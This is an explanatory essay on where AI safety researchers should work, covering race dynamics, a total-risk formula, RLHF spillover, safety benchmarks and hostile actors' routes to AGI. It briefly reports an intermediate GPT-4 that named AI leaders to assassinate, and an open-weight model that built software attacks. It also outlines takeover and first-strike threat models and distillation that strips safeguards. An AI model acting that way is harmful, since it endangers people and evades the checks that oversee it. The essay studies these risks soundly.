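# Alignment work, capabilities work and the race to reach AGI before hostile actors

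## What do the two sides disagree about?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. Several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are trying to build it, and many people at them think it could end in catastrophe. In 2023 the chief executives of all three agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should rank alongside pandemics and nuclear war, according to a syndicated article published by NDTV in September 2026.

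Researchers who fear the same catastrophe from AGI disagree about where to work. Some say they should work together at a careful frontier company so that it reaches AGI before careless or hostile rivals do. Others answer that such a company is one more competitor, which speeds up the race and makes everyone else less cautious. The two sides mostly disagree about how other companies would respond if a careful company sped up or its staff quit.

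### The terms

Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Capabilities research is work on making AI systems able to do more, or to do it faster or more cheaply. A contributor to *Alignment and capabilities*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls an AI system aligned if it tries to do what its designer meant it to try to do. If an aligned system tries and fails, it lacks capability. The same contributor points out that if "capabilities" means anything that makes an AI more useful to a person or a company, then alignment research is just a small part of capabilities research, because people want systems that do as they intend. The definitions here are therefore based on the aim of the work, which may differ from its effects.

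A safety researcher is anyone whose main work is reducing the risks of AI, including alignment, evaluation (testing what a system can and will do) and security against misuse. A frontier company is one that trains models at or near the highest current level of capability.

People don't agree on how capable a system must be to count as AGI. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a statement of Google DeepMind's approach, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set the bar at the 99th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. They thought it plausible that developers would build powerful AI systems by 2030. Talk of who "arrives first" treats AGI as a single event on a single day, which is a simplification and probably a large one.

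Two kinds of catastrophe matter most here: loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and nobody can stop them, and misuse, in which people deliberately use an AI system to do harm. Shah and colleagues define misuse more narrowly, as a user instructing an AI system to cause harm against the developer's intent. That definition suits a company worried about what its customers might do, but it leaves out harm that the developer itself intends, which is a good part of the reason people think it matters who reaches AGI first.

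Developers can be sorted by what they would do. A careful developer would accept delay or other sacrifices to lower the risk of catastrophe. A careless developer means no harm but would accept little delay or sacrifice for safety. A hostile actor is a state, group or person that would use AGI to dominate others or cause mass harm. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) describes the premise on which he believes Anthropic's founders acted. The people in that premise fit the definition of a careful developer almost exactly, because they understand the risks of AGI deeply and will make sacrifices to avoid them. Whether Anthropic or any other company fits the definition has to be judged from evidence of its conduct, and its own claim to be careful is not enough.

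A developer's lead is the time a rival would need to match its current system. If the most capable developer has a system in January that its nearest rival can't match until July, the lead is six months.

### Alexander's dilemma

In his 2022 Astral Codex Ten post *Why Not Slow AI Progress?*, Scott Alexander compared AI safety to an imaginary "fossil fuel community" in which oil companies and environmental activists went to the same parties and sometimes swapped jobs. Many people in AI safety believed that unaligned AI could end the world and that the best hope was to delay it, yet they were on friendly terms with the companies building AI. Readers kept asking Alexander why the movement did not fight those companies the way environmentalists fight Exxon.

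Alexander answered that people worried about AI had helped to found the leading companies (DeepMind, then OpenAI, then Anthropic, which a group of OpenAI's safety researchers started), and that people with the same worries had put up much of Anthropic's early money. He also argued that a campaign of shame would do most damage to the companies whose leaders and staff listen to such arguments. If those companies slowed down, or their employees complained and quit, the technological lead would pass to competitors just behind them that cared less, such as Facebook and Salesforce. He asked whether a worried person would prefer OpenAI reaching superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) in 2040 or Facebook reaching it in 2044. Government regulation might hold back every American company at once, but not China, so he added a third option, China reaching it in 2048.

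If the people most worried about AGI stay out of the race, less worried people may reach it first. Alexander also saw the opposite risk, that worried people who take part may speed up what they fear. He wrote that OpenAI's founders could not claim to be trying to avoid a race, because by founding the company they had probably started one against DeepMind.

He was fairly firmly opposed to turning against the companies, and called the argument for doing so "pretty slim". But his conclusion depends a good deal on dates that he said he had made up, which give OpenAI a lead of four years over Facebook and eight over China. He also offered a different pair of dates, 2030 and 2060, and allowed that the thirty extra years might bring an alignment revolution so thorough that even sceptics would pay attention. Abstaining looks much better with those dates. The choice therefore depends partly on how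 long the wait would be and how much alignment research could be done in that time.

The essay reflects the time when it was written. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, listed Meta (Facebook's parent) among the leading companies in its August 2024 update, with Mistral and xAI as contenders. It did not list Salesforce. If one company gives up its lead, it is hard to predict years ahead who will take it.

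People at Anthropic still faced this dilemma in 2026. According to Financial Express' *'I resigned from Anthropic'* (2026), the researcher Jacob Coxon said on leaving the company in September 2026 that his colleagues understood the stakes well but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to do it themselves. Zarkesh, who left at about the same time, has come to fear Anthropic's own effect on the race, which he believes the company significantly accelerated by pushing the frontier itself and by adding to the pressure on OpenAI and Google. Both are former insiders reporting beliefs and impressions, so their accounts are good evidence of how people at Anthropic reason, but much weaker evidence of what the race would have looked like without Anthropic.

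According to the article that NDTV carried, people who worry about AI give two reasons for building it besides the race. Some think the benefits are worth the risk, and others think nobody can learn to make a dangerous system safe without building one. Someone who holds either view might work at a frontier company even if it had no rivals.

### Three places to work

Safety researchers can gather in one careful frontier company. This choice differs from others in that its supporters want the company itself to succeed, so the argument covers more than safety jobs. Zarkesh, for example, joined Anthropic in October 2024 to do reinforcement learning research on computer use (roughly, training a model by trial and error to operate a computer) and later led a team that built research infrastructure. Little of that sounds like alignment research, yet he joined largely because of the premise of a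 careful company. 80,000 Hours argues in its guide that helping an unusually responsible company move faster could reduce the danger from less cautious projects, even if AGI comes sooner as a result, but adds that one has to believe such a company exists.

They can also spread across the frontier companies, both careful and careless, and take the jobs that most directly affect risk: alignment, the security of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy), and the rules for releasing new systems. 80,000 Hours thinks a person in one of these jobs can lower the risk even if the employer as a whole raises it. The main attraction is that a researcher inside a company may have stronger models, more computing power, more information and better-placed colleagues than anyone outside. Staff at rival companies could also act together. In autumn 2026, Alexander's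 *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, on Astral Codex Ten, proposed that employee groups at OpenAI and Anthropic might jointly refuse to build a design they thought dangerous, so that neither company would have to fear the other building it first.

Or they can work outside all of them. Not many years ago that would have meant a university. But training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars, as Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports, and safety research has moved increasingly into the companies themselves and into non-profits with more money and speed than a computer science department. "Outside" now covers several quite different jobs:

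- Checking the companies. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, explains his move to METR, an independent organisation that evaluates how safe the companies' systems are.
- Building something else. Yoshua Bengio (2026), in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, invites researchers to non-profits like his own LawZero, which is trying to build AI that is safe by design and to which, he writes, Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million.
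- Stopping, and telling everyone else to stop.

In 2026, Alexander named that last position "SURA", for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". He says its supporters believe that employees who take the alignment problem seriously should quit, whether they work on capabilities or alignment, and even if they think their company is better than its rivals. Alexander opposes the position, and his definition seems to reflect this, since it includes having no plan for what happens if the race continues anyway. A reply, *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, defends calls to stop, but notes that Alexander also supports a global pause and that the practical differences are smaller than they first appear.

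### A formula for total risk

All of these positions make claims about two quantities. Call p the chance that a given developer reaches AGI first, and r the chance of catastrophe if it does. Multiply the two for each developer and add up the results:

total risk = p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + p₃r₃ + …

The numbers in this example are invented. One careful developer has r = 0.2, and every other developer has r = 0.4. The careful developer starts with a 0.3 chance of reaching AGI first, which rises to 0.5 when worried researchers join it. In the last row, their arrival has also made competition fiercer, so every developer takes less care and every r rises by 0.05.

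| Situation (invented numbers) | Careful developer, p × r | All others, p × r | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 | 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Careful developer gains ground | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 | 0.30 |
| The same, with fiercer competition | 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 | 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.225 | 0.35 |

Gathering in the careful company cuts the risk from 0.34 to 0.30 if nobody reacts, but raises it to 0.35 if everyone reacts by taking a bit less care.

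Moving probability to the careful developer reduces the risk by the amount moved times the gap between the two values of r, here 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Fiercer competition makes every developer less careful and raises r by 0.05. Because some developer always arrives first, the overall risk rises by the full 0.05. Any rise in r above 0.04 outweighs the benefit. If the gap were half as large, with r = 0.3 against 0.4, the benefit would shrink to 0.02, and a rise in r of just 0.02 would cancel it.

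The benefit also depends on who loses the probability. It is zero if the careful developer gains its 0.2 from an equally careful rival, but 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 if the 0.2 comes from a hostile actor with an (also invented) r of 0.9. In the second case, the world would still be better off even with considerable extra recklessness.

The formula has no dates, so r has to reflect the value of time. If a later arrival lets alignment research get further, every r is lower. A careful developer's r also has to include whatever happens next, such as a careless rival catching up three months later. The values of p add up to 1 only if someone eventually reaches AGI, so a lasting worldwide halt would make the sum smaller, which is how the formula accounts for a pause. The values of p and r can also change together, since a developer may well gain ground by taking less care.

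In asking about OpenAI and Facebook, Alexander assumes that r differs meaningfully between developers. Bengio rejects the claim that one company must reach AGI before the others, because he thinks none of them, and neither the United States nor China, is prepared to build AI safely. If every r is high and roughly equal, it hardly matters whose p goes up. Benton thinks competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety, which would raise r for all of them. Someone could accept both that r differs between developers and that competition raises it for everyone, and would then have to ask which effect is bigger.

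Nobody can measure these values directly, and estimates of them vary widely. It is easier to judge whether a staffing choice raises or lowers them, and roughly by how much. A researcher who lowers r at one company reduces total risk by that amount times the company's p, so the same improvement is worth more at a company that is more likely to win. But if the work also makes the company's models more capable, it changes the company's p as well, and perhaps its rivals' r. The effect of a staffing choice therefore depends first on whether safety work can lower r without raising p.

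## Can safety work be kept apart from work that makes AI more capable?

Spillover is a gain in capability that results from safety work. The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method that alignment researchers developed and OpenAI later used to build ChatGPT.

### From alignment research to ChatGPT

A language model that has only learned to predict text is awkward to use. Someone who types in a question may get an answer, but may also get five more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet. RLHF turns such a model into an assistant in three steps:

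1. The model writes several answers to the same request, and people say which one they prefer.
2. The developers train another model, called the reward model, to predict those preferences by giving every answer a score.
3. They adjust the language model by trial and error so that its answers score higher.

For the reward model, developers usually assume that a difference in scores translates into a probability:

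P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Two answers with equal scores should each win half the time, and an answer that scores one point higher should win about 73% of the time. Once the reward model predicts well, it can score far more answers than people could read, so a fairly small amount of human judgement can shape the whole system.

RLHF trains a model to do whatever the raters reward, whether or not it is safe. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) report in *Safeguarding the safeguards* that OpenAI first used RLHF to make GPT-4 as helpful as possible and only then ran another round to make it harmless. When a tester of the intermediate version posed as an anti-AI radical who wanted to slow progress down, the model suggested assassinating leaders in the field and gave names.

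Paul Christiano was the first author of the 2017 paper that prototyped RLHF, according to *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, defends the work he did on it at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020. He thought the simplest plausible way to align a model was to have people judge its actions and train it to act in ways they rated highly. He expected this to fail eventually, because people can't always tell whether an action has good consequences, and because a system might behave well until it was too late to correct it. He wanted to work on fixes, but they all involved learning from expensive human judgements, which most of the machine learning researchers he talked to before 2017 thought was impractical. So he set out to show that it could work.

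By Christiano's account, the 2017 project went surprisingly well. In 2018 his colleague Geoffrey Irving started a larger team to apply the method to language models, which had to build a lot of training infrastructure before it finished its first project in 2019. Christiano later took over the team, which polished the method until it seemed ready for real products, and some members then began putting it into them. Each step makes sense as alignment research, and together they gave OpenAI a method for making assistants that people would pay for.

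### How much did RLHF speed up the race?

Christiano published his defence in January 2023, about two months after ChatGPT's release. The argument in the comments is now historical, but it is still the most detailed public attempt by the people involved to quantify the spillover from safety work into capabilities.

He defended the work by arguing that researchers can hardly study the harder problems of alignment until someone has built the basic solution. They can't persuade others that RLHF will fail in some subtle way if nobody has tried it, and proposals such as debate (in which AI systems argue against each other before a human judge) use the same techniques. He thought the work did little to speed up AI progress, because training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well, other people would have developed RLHF before long, and safety researchers are a small part of the field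 and aren't trying to speed it up. He compared avoiding RLHF to lobbying against improvements to the tax code so that taxes would hurt more and the public would oppose them.

Christiano's main critic in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* found this baffling. The critic thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3, which OpenAI had released well over a year earlier, and ChatGPT, which had just set off a race between Google and Microsoft. No other company focused on capabilities had set up its own RLHF programme, apart from Anthropic, whose staff were largely the same people. The critic estimated that ChatGPT had led to around $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities research and credited RLHF with at least half of that. Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded because it was easy to use and because the public had not noticed how good language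 models had become. He thought OpenAI could have had much the same success by training on examples of good conversations.

Neither of them had much evidence. Comparing two versions of one OpenAI model came close to a test. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate answers that people had rated highly, and text-davinci-003 with full RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons that showed a real but modest difference. Commenters on the post pointed out that the two versions may also have differed in other ways. The critic's best example was Sydney, Microsoft's erratic Bing chatbot, which the critic considered commercially useless. Sydney seemed to show what an assistant without RLHF was like, but that depended on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained it.

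Their estimates were closer than the tone of the exchange suggested. The critic put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, which would make the extra $10 billion 2% to 5% of the total, and Christiano was willing to accept that. He guessed that AGI would arrive one to four weeks later if ChatGPT had not been released. The critic guessed 8 to 16 weeks, arguing that the extra money was aimed more directly at AGI than most investment. In a later footnote, Christiano estimated that all his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by "a few days".

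Even the critic's highest figure is under four months, though that could matter a great deal if alignment research was going well during that time. The critic worried more about how many companies ChatGPT had drawn in, since Google and Microsoft seemed less careful than the companies then in the lead. In terms of total risk, their entry would raise every developer's r as well as bring the date forward.

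Christiano made two concessions that seem to me more damaging than the argument about weeks. He thought safety-minded people had done more harm by helping to train language models at all than by inventing RLHF. He also admitted that most of the follow-up work RLHF was meant to enable had not worked well on models as large as GPT-3. He had expected this work to start succeeding on models about a hundred times smaller than it actually needed, so researchers could have done other things while waiting for someone else to develop RLHF.

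### Progress on safeguards relative to capabilities

Speeding up AI capabilities by a few days or weeks might be worth it for a large improvement in safety. Guest and colleagues call the underlying difficulty the "relative progress problem". They think society should want a high ratio of progress on safeguards to progress on dangerous capabilities, and that some alignment work lowers this ratio even though it achieves its aims.

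Suppose that safeguards stand at 40 points and capabilities at 100, and that a project adds 5 points to safeguards and 20 to capabilities. These numbers are invented, and nobody has such a scale.

| Situation (invented numbers) | Safeguards | Capabilities | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the project | 40 | 100 | 0.40 |
| After the project | 45 | 120 | 0.375 |
| No project, but others add 15 points of capability anyway | 40 | 115 | 0.35 |

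The project makes AI safer in one sense, since safeguards rise from 40 to 45, but the ratio of safeguards to capability falls from 0.40 to 0.375. The project could add at most 12.5 points of capability without lowering the ratio. The last row shows why Christiano and his critic argued so much about what others would have done. If rivals would soon have made 15 of the 20 points of progress themselves, the ratio would have fallen to 0.35 without the project, so the project helps.

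Guest and colleagues describe four ways in which alignment work can speed up capabilities:

- It makes current systems more useful, which brings in money for the next generation and gives AI researchers better tools.
- It produces insights that help people design more capable systems. One group working on models that can handle longer texts wrote that they could not have done it without ideas from interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.
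- Researchers who mainly want to advance capabilities may describe their work as safety research to get funding.
- Warnings about how dangerous AI could be also tell people how powerful it could be, which may lead some of them to build it, as the founding of the leading companies suggests.

They suspect that the insights and the warnings make little difference now, because so many people are already trying to build more capable systems. So usefulness is probably the largest source of spillover, and it was the one at issue with RLHF.

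The ratio adds up everyone's progress, so it doesn't show who gains. Someone who wants a careful company to reach AGI first would welcome spillover that stays inside that company, because it raises the company's p. But OpenAI published its RLHF research, so anyone could use it. Guest and colleagues suggest that researchers could share some findings only with people who work on safeguards, but admit this would often be a bad idea because other scientists could not check the findings or build on them.

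### Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

Putting real numbers into that table would require measuring safety separately from capability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether the field's benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) could do this. They use the title word to mean presenting gains in capability as gains in safety.

They took 26 chat models and collected their scores on 12 capability benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, medical questions and common sense. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that varied most across the models. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used it as each model's capabilities score. For each safety benchmark, they ranked the models by capabilities score and by safety score, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation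 of 100% means the rankings are identical, zero means they are unrelated, and a negative figure means that more capable models tend to do worse on safety.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
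| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| Calibration error | Knowing how likely one is to be right | 20.1% |
| GCG | Resisting automated attacks on a model's safeguards | −28.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking behaviour in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

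For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. By that standard, MT-Bench, a common test of alignment, looks like another capability benchmark. Ren and colleagues concluded that about half of the safety benchmarks they examined mostly tracked general capability. A company could raise its scores on those just by training a larger model.

The correlations don't measure spillover. They show that more capable models score higher on TruthfulQA, but not that working on truthfulness makes a model more capable. Ren and colleagues point out that a low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is good. Their results date from 2024, and the models they tested included Llama 3 and Mixtral. A new training method could change how any of these properties varies with capability, so they recommend checking the correlations again as methods change.

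The negative figures are probably the most useful for a researcher choosing a project. Sycophancy got worse as these models became more capable, so ordinary progress was not going to fix it. Work on such a problem is less likely to duplicate what capabilities researchers would do anyway.

### What if safety research also advances capability?

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) includes spillover in a mathematical model of one AI company. The company starts by giving 50% of its computing power to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. At full speed, it takes 18 months to get from a system that can automate coding to one that outperforms top experts at everything, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way. Some of these figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the rest are Gan's own assumptions.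 A regulator wants to lower the risk by moving computing power into safety research, but can impose only limited losses on customers and limited delays.

In Gan's model, the pace of research is proportional to the square root of the computing power used for it. Suppose the regulator cuts capability research's share of computing power from 50% to 40% and raises safety research's share from 5% to 15%. Without spillover, capability research slows to √(0.40/0.50), or about 89% of its original pace. With spillover, Gan counts each unit of computing power used for safety as 0.2 units of capability research. The pace is then √(0.43/0.51), or about 92%, so spillover removes about a quarter of the slowdown.

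Gan then asks what happens if the regulator has to fix the shares before knowing how safety research will turn out. He considers 13 possibilities. In the ten without spillover, the best fixed rule under his main budget raises the chance of catastrophe by at most 0.15 percentage points compared with a fully informed choice from the same set of rules. With spillover, the difference can reach 5.90 points if customers can use the computing power that capability research frees up as soon as that research finishes. Finding out whether spillover exists would remove that loss, but finding out whether safety research is unproductive would not reduce it.

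In Gan's model, safety research that also advances capability delays progress less, so customers lose less and the regulator can choose more of it. A regulator who doesn't know about this spillover chooses too little safety research. Christiano's critic, by contrast, saw the spillover as a drawback.

Much of the disagreement comes from what Gan leaves out. The model has only one company and represents its rivals as a fixed deadline, so no competitor can copy the safety research or speed up in response. Those were the critic's worries about ChatGPT. The value of 0.2 is also an assumption. Still, the model suggests that knowing the actual size of the spillover would be very valuable.

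### Reasons to advance capabilities on purpose

The spillover from safety work into capabilities discussed so far has been accidental. Some people argue that someone who cares about safety should sometimes deliberately try to advance capabilities.

Some kinds of AI may be safer than others, and *When capabilities work is the safe bet*, a short online post, applies this argument to large language models (LLMs). The numbers here are invented to illustrate the post's reasoning. Suppose there is a 0.5 chance that the first superintelligence is an LLM, and that the chance of catastrophe is 0.2 if it is and 0.8 if it isn't. The total risk is then 0.50. Suppose also that one brilliant researcher can change any of these numbers by a tenth of its value. Making LLMs safer lowers the total risk to 0.49, while making it more likely that the first superintelligence is an LLM lowers it to 0.47. In this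 example, capabilities research on LLMs reduces risk more than safety research on them.

But making the more dangerous kind of AI safer lowers the risk to 0.46, which is better still, and the order is the same in the post's own example. The post also warns that the three changes may not be equally easy, especially as so many people are already trying to make LLMs succeed, but it doesn't account for time. If faster work on LLMs also made superintelligence arrive before alignment research was ready, and this added just 0.03 to the risk on both routes, the benefit of that faster work would be gone.

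A more common argument is that researchers learn more from stronger models. Christiano expects most effective safety work to happen once systems are close to being dangerous, because only those systems will show realistic forms of deception. He also worries about an "overhang", meaning capabilities that existing technology allows but nobody has brought out yet. He argues that if people hold back, they will underestimate AI for longer and then face a more sudden jump. He would rather an AGI cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion, because that would leave less room for a sudden increase in spending.

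The AI company Conjecture answered him in 2023 with *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*. It argued that the field is too small to assume that someone else will soon make any given discovery, and that if every alignment researcher reasoned that way, their small accelerations would add up. It also argued that bringing out hidden capabilities is hard to distinguish from discovering new ones. For example, a few people knew for years that models reason better when they write out their steps, and Conjecture thinks progress was much slower until the idea spread. It added that capabilities research brings money and prestige, and that any one group can go ahead without asking the others. Conjecture therefore wanted the case for advancing capabilities to be overwhelming, not just plausible.

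The best-known claim in Conjecture's post was that small accelerations compound, but critics in the comments had the stronger argument. If capability grows exponentially and doubles every year, a discovery that instantly adds 1% brings every later milestone forward by about five days, whenever the discovery is made. The number of days saved stays the same even as the extra capability grows. One commenter suggested that Conjecture might be right if growth were faster than exponential. In a simple model where the growth rate is itself proportional to capability, a 1% gain cuts the remaining time by about 1%, which is 36 days if ten years remain and less than four if one year remains. Early accelerations would then matter more than late ones. AI systems that speed up AI research could produce growth like that, so Conjecture's conclusion may be right even though its graph doesn't support it.

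The same commenter on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* also argued that closing an overhang early is clearly good only if someone would almost certainly have closed it anyway and if doing it early doesn't attract more money or lead to further discoveries. ChatGPT fails that test because it increased investment, as Christiano himself accepted.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2023 that a company's ability to align its AGI may be what limits its ability to deploy it. Current methods rely on people checking what a model does, which will stop working once a model writes, say, 100,000 lines of code that nobody can follow. He doubted that any society would let a company deploy a system with a 10% chance of destroying humanity. Governments had seemed to ignore covid in February 2020, but a few weeks later much of the world was in lockdown. If the response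 to AGI is anything like as intense, a company that can't show its system is safe won't be able to deploy it, however capable it is. On this view, even a reckless company that mainly wants to win the race should invest heavily in alignment, which would raise its p and lower its r.

Gan's paper provides some support for this. It cites Anthropic's statement to investors that the company has delayed releases and limited access to models so that safety measures could keep up. But that is the company's own account of its decisions, and it is little evidence of what a careless developer would do under pressure.

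Alignment research that only partly succeeds could also make things worse. Guest and colleagues call this the "dangerous valley problem", in which a system may become safe enough for its developer to want to release it while still being too dangerous for everyone else. Suppose a company would deploy a system with an 8% chance of causing a catastrophe, but never one with a 30% chance. Alignment research that cuts the risk from 30% to 8% then raises the actual danger from deployment from zero to 8%. Aschenbrenner's argument therefore requires a public or a regulator who can tell a safe system from one that only looks safe enough to sell.

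### Is the line clear enough to organise a field around?

Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, thinks the distinction between alignment and capabilities helps a person choose what to work on but is too unclear to organise a society around. Safety researchers disagree about which work belongs on which side, and the same people often do both. He expects that a political movement that tried to promote one and prevent the other would produce bad advocacy and corrupt institutions. If alignment researchers had to prove that their work had no effect on capabilities, they would never get anything done, just as nobody could develop renewable energy without emitting some carbon. He also doubts that the world could solve alignment without experimenting on AI, which he compares to asking medieval theologians to work out physics.

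The reviewers of *Safeguarding the safeguards* sometimes disagreed with its examples of work that mostly reduces risk, which tends to support him. Ren and colleagues' finding that plausible arguments were a poor guide to which benchmarks tracked capability also supports him. But they draw the opposite conclusion from it, and propose to define safety research as work on goals that measurement shows to be separable from general capability. That could settle some disputes about benchmarks, but it would be little help in judging a project like RLHF in 2017, whose effects depended on what OpenAI and its rivals did with it years later.

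Another reply to Ngo is that the two mistakes are not equally bad. Solving alignment too early does no harm, while reaching AGI before solving it could be a disaster, so people should be cautious about work near the line even if they can't say exactly where the line is. Ngo could accept that as advice to a researcher choosing between two projects. Turning it into a rule that a government could enforce is much harder, because the rule would have to define which experiments count.

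## Who are the hostile actors, and how far behind are they?

The formula for total risk implies that a careful company at the frontier is much more valuable if a hostile actor might otherwise reach AGI first. Most hostile actors have no realistic chance of getting there first, though some could do a lot of harm with AI that others built.

Careless companies are a separate problem from hostile actors, because evidence of danger or a new law might change their behaviour, whereas someone who wanted to cause harm would be much harder to deter.

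### Three kinds of hostile actor

An authoritarian state is the only outsider that could plausibly build AGI first, and people who worry about this usually mean China. In one of Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028, authoritarian governments shape the rules for AI and the best models make large-scale automated repression possible. Anthropic competes with Chinese companies, so it also has a commercial interest in this argument.

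The leading Chinese models come from companies rather than from the state. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* lists large technology companies such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and start-ups such as DeepSeek and Zhipu. Like American companies, any of them might be careful or careless. The fear is that the Chinese state would use their models to dominate others. In written testimony to a US House committee, Chan noted that China's military and security agencies have long wanted AI for both defence and attack, although national programmes concentrate on areas such as manufacturing, health care and education. But Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Evidence about how the Chinese state would use AGI is much weaker than evidence about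 the capabilities of Chinese models.

Criminal and terrorist groups lack the chips and money to train a frontier model, so they can only misuse models that others have built. In the formula, their p is close to zero, and the harm they might do is part of r for any developer whose models they could obtain.

People inside a leading company or government could try to seize power with AI their institution already controls, so they don't have to catch up with anyone.

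A group that gets AGI late might still be dangerous. The online post *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* argues that AGI which follows orders will spread to more owners unless someone prevents it, and that the first owner to attack will probably win. This gives the most ruthless owner an advantage, because decent people would hesitate. A commenter objected that if a first strike worked that well, the first group to get AGI could use one to stop anyone else from getting it. The reply was that decent people might still put off a strike because it could be bloody.

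### Training their own models

Training a frontier model takes chips, electricity, data, skilled researchers and a lot of money. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that advanced chips and memory are what hold China back. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but that doesn't help much without the chips to use it. Chinese and American companies start from largely the same data, most of it from the Western internet. Chinese researchers also aren't leaving America in large numbers. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025.

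The leading American companies have roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as the Chinese ones, even counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*. Each step up in capability takes several times as much computing power as the one before, which limits how far ahead this advantage puts the American companies. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, estimated from past trends that it should give them a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months. If that relationship holds, China could cut the ratio from 16 to 8 and gain only about three months.

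Chinese companies' access to chips may be getting worse. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) reported in late November that their models could fall up to nine months behind, and blamed export controls, China's still-maturing chip technology and a crackdown on distillation. Chinese companies are also short of money. According to 80,000 Hours, China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn.

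### Downloading open weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download the model, change it and run it. That takes some hardware, but far less than training does. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the developer then can't monitor how people use the model, ban users or withdraw the model, and that users can remove its safeguards.

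Running these models can also be cheap. One of AISI's tests is a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. At advertised prices, a long run of this test costs about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 (from Z.ai, formerly Zhipu) and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The cheaper models didn't get as far in the attack.

Open-weight models are probably the most realistic route to advanced AI for criminals and terrorists. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that one such model refused most openly malicious requests but never refused to develop a software attack when the request had no obviously malicious purpose. In October 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI found that the model's successor, GLM-5.3, could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks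 before the fixes reached users, for about $1,000 each (*Open-weight models*).

Publishing weights lets organisations run models without sending their data to anyone, and AISI's researchers use published models for safety work. But it also makes criminals' lag behind the frontier depend heavily on which models companies publish. Most leading Chinese companies publish their best models. A careful American company can't stop that, though it may influence how good those models are, since Chinese companies learn from American ones.

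### Stealing weights

A thief needs access to the systems where a developer stores its model weights, or help from someone with access, and then enough chips to run the stolen model. The thief could obtain a model that the developer has never released, so theft could eliminate a lead overnight, although a thief without the staff and chips to improve the model would soon fall behind again. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who think espionage would make any country's advantage short-lived.

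The best-known public case of a company losing control of its model weights is a leak in March 2023, when someone posted the weights of Meta's first Llama model online about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. Little is publicly known about attempts by states to steal frontier weights, but that isn't very reassuring, because thieves and victims both have reasons to keep quiet.

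Each more capable model that a careful company trains is also more valuable to steal. If the company's security is poor, its work may end up strengthening the state it wanted to beat.

### Learning from another model's outputs

In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) described distillation as prompting one AI model for outputs that a developer can use to train another. The follower needs its own computing power and access to the stronger model. The Frontier Model Forum, a body set up by leading AI companies, says in its brief *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) that the new model's capabilities depend partly on how many outputs the follower can collect and how much computing power it has for training. The new model may copy the stronger model's capabilities without its safeguards.

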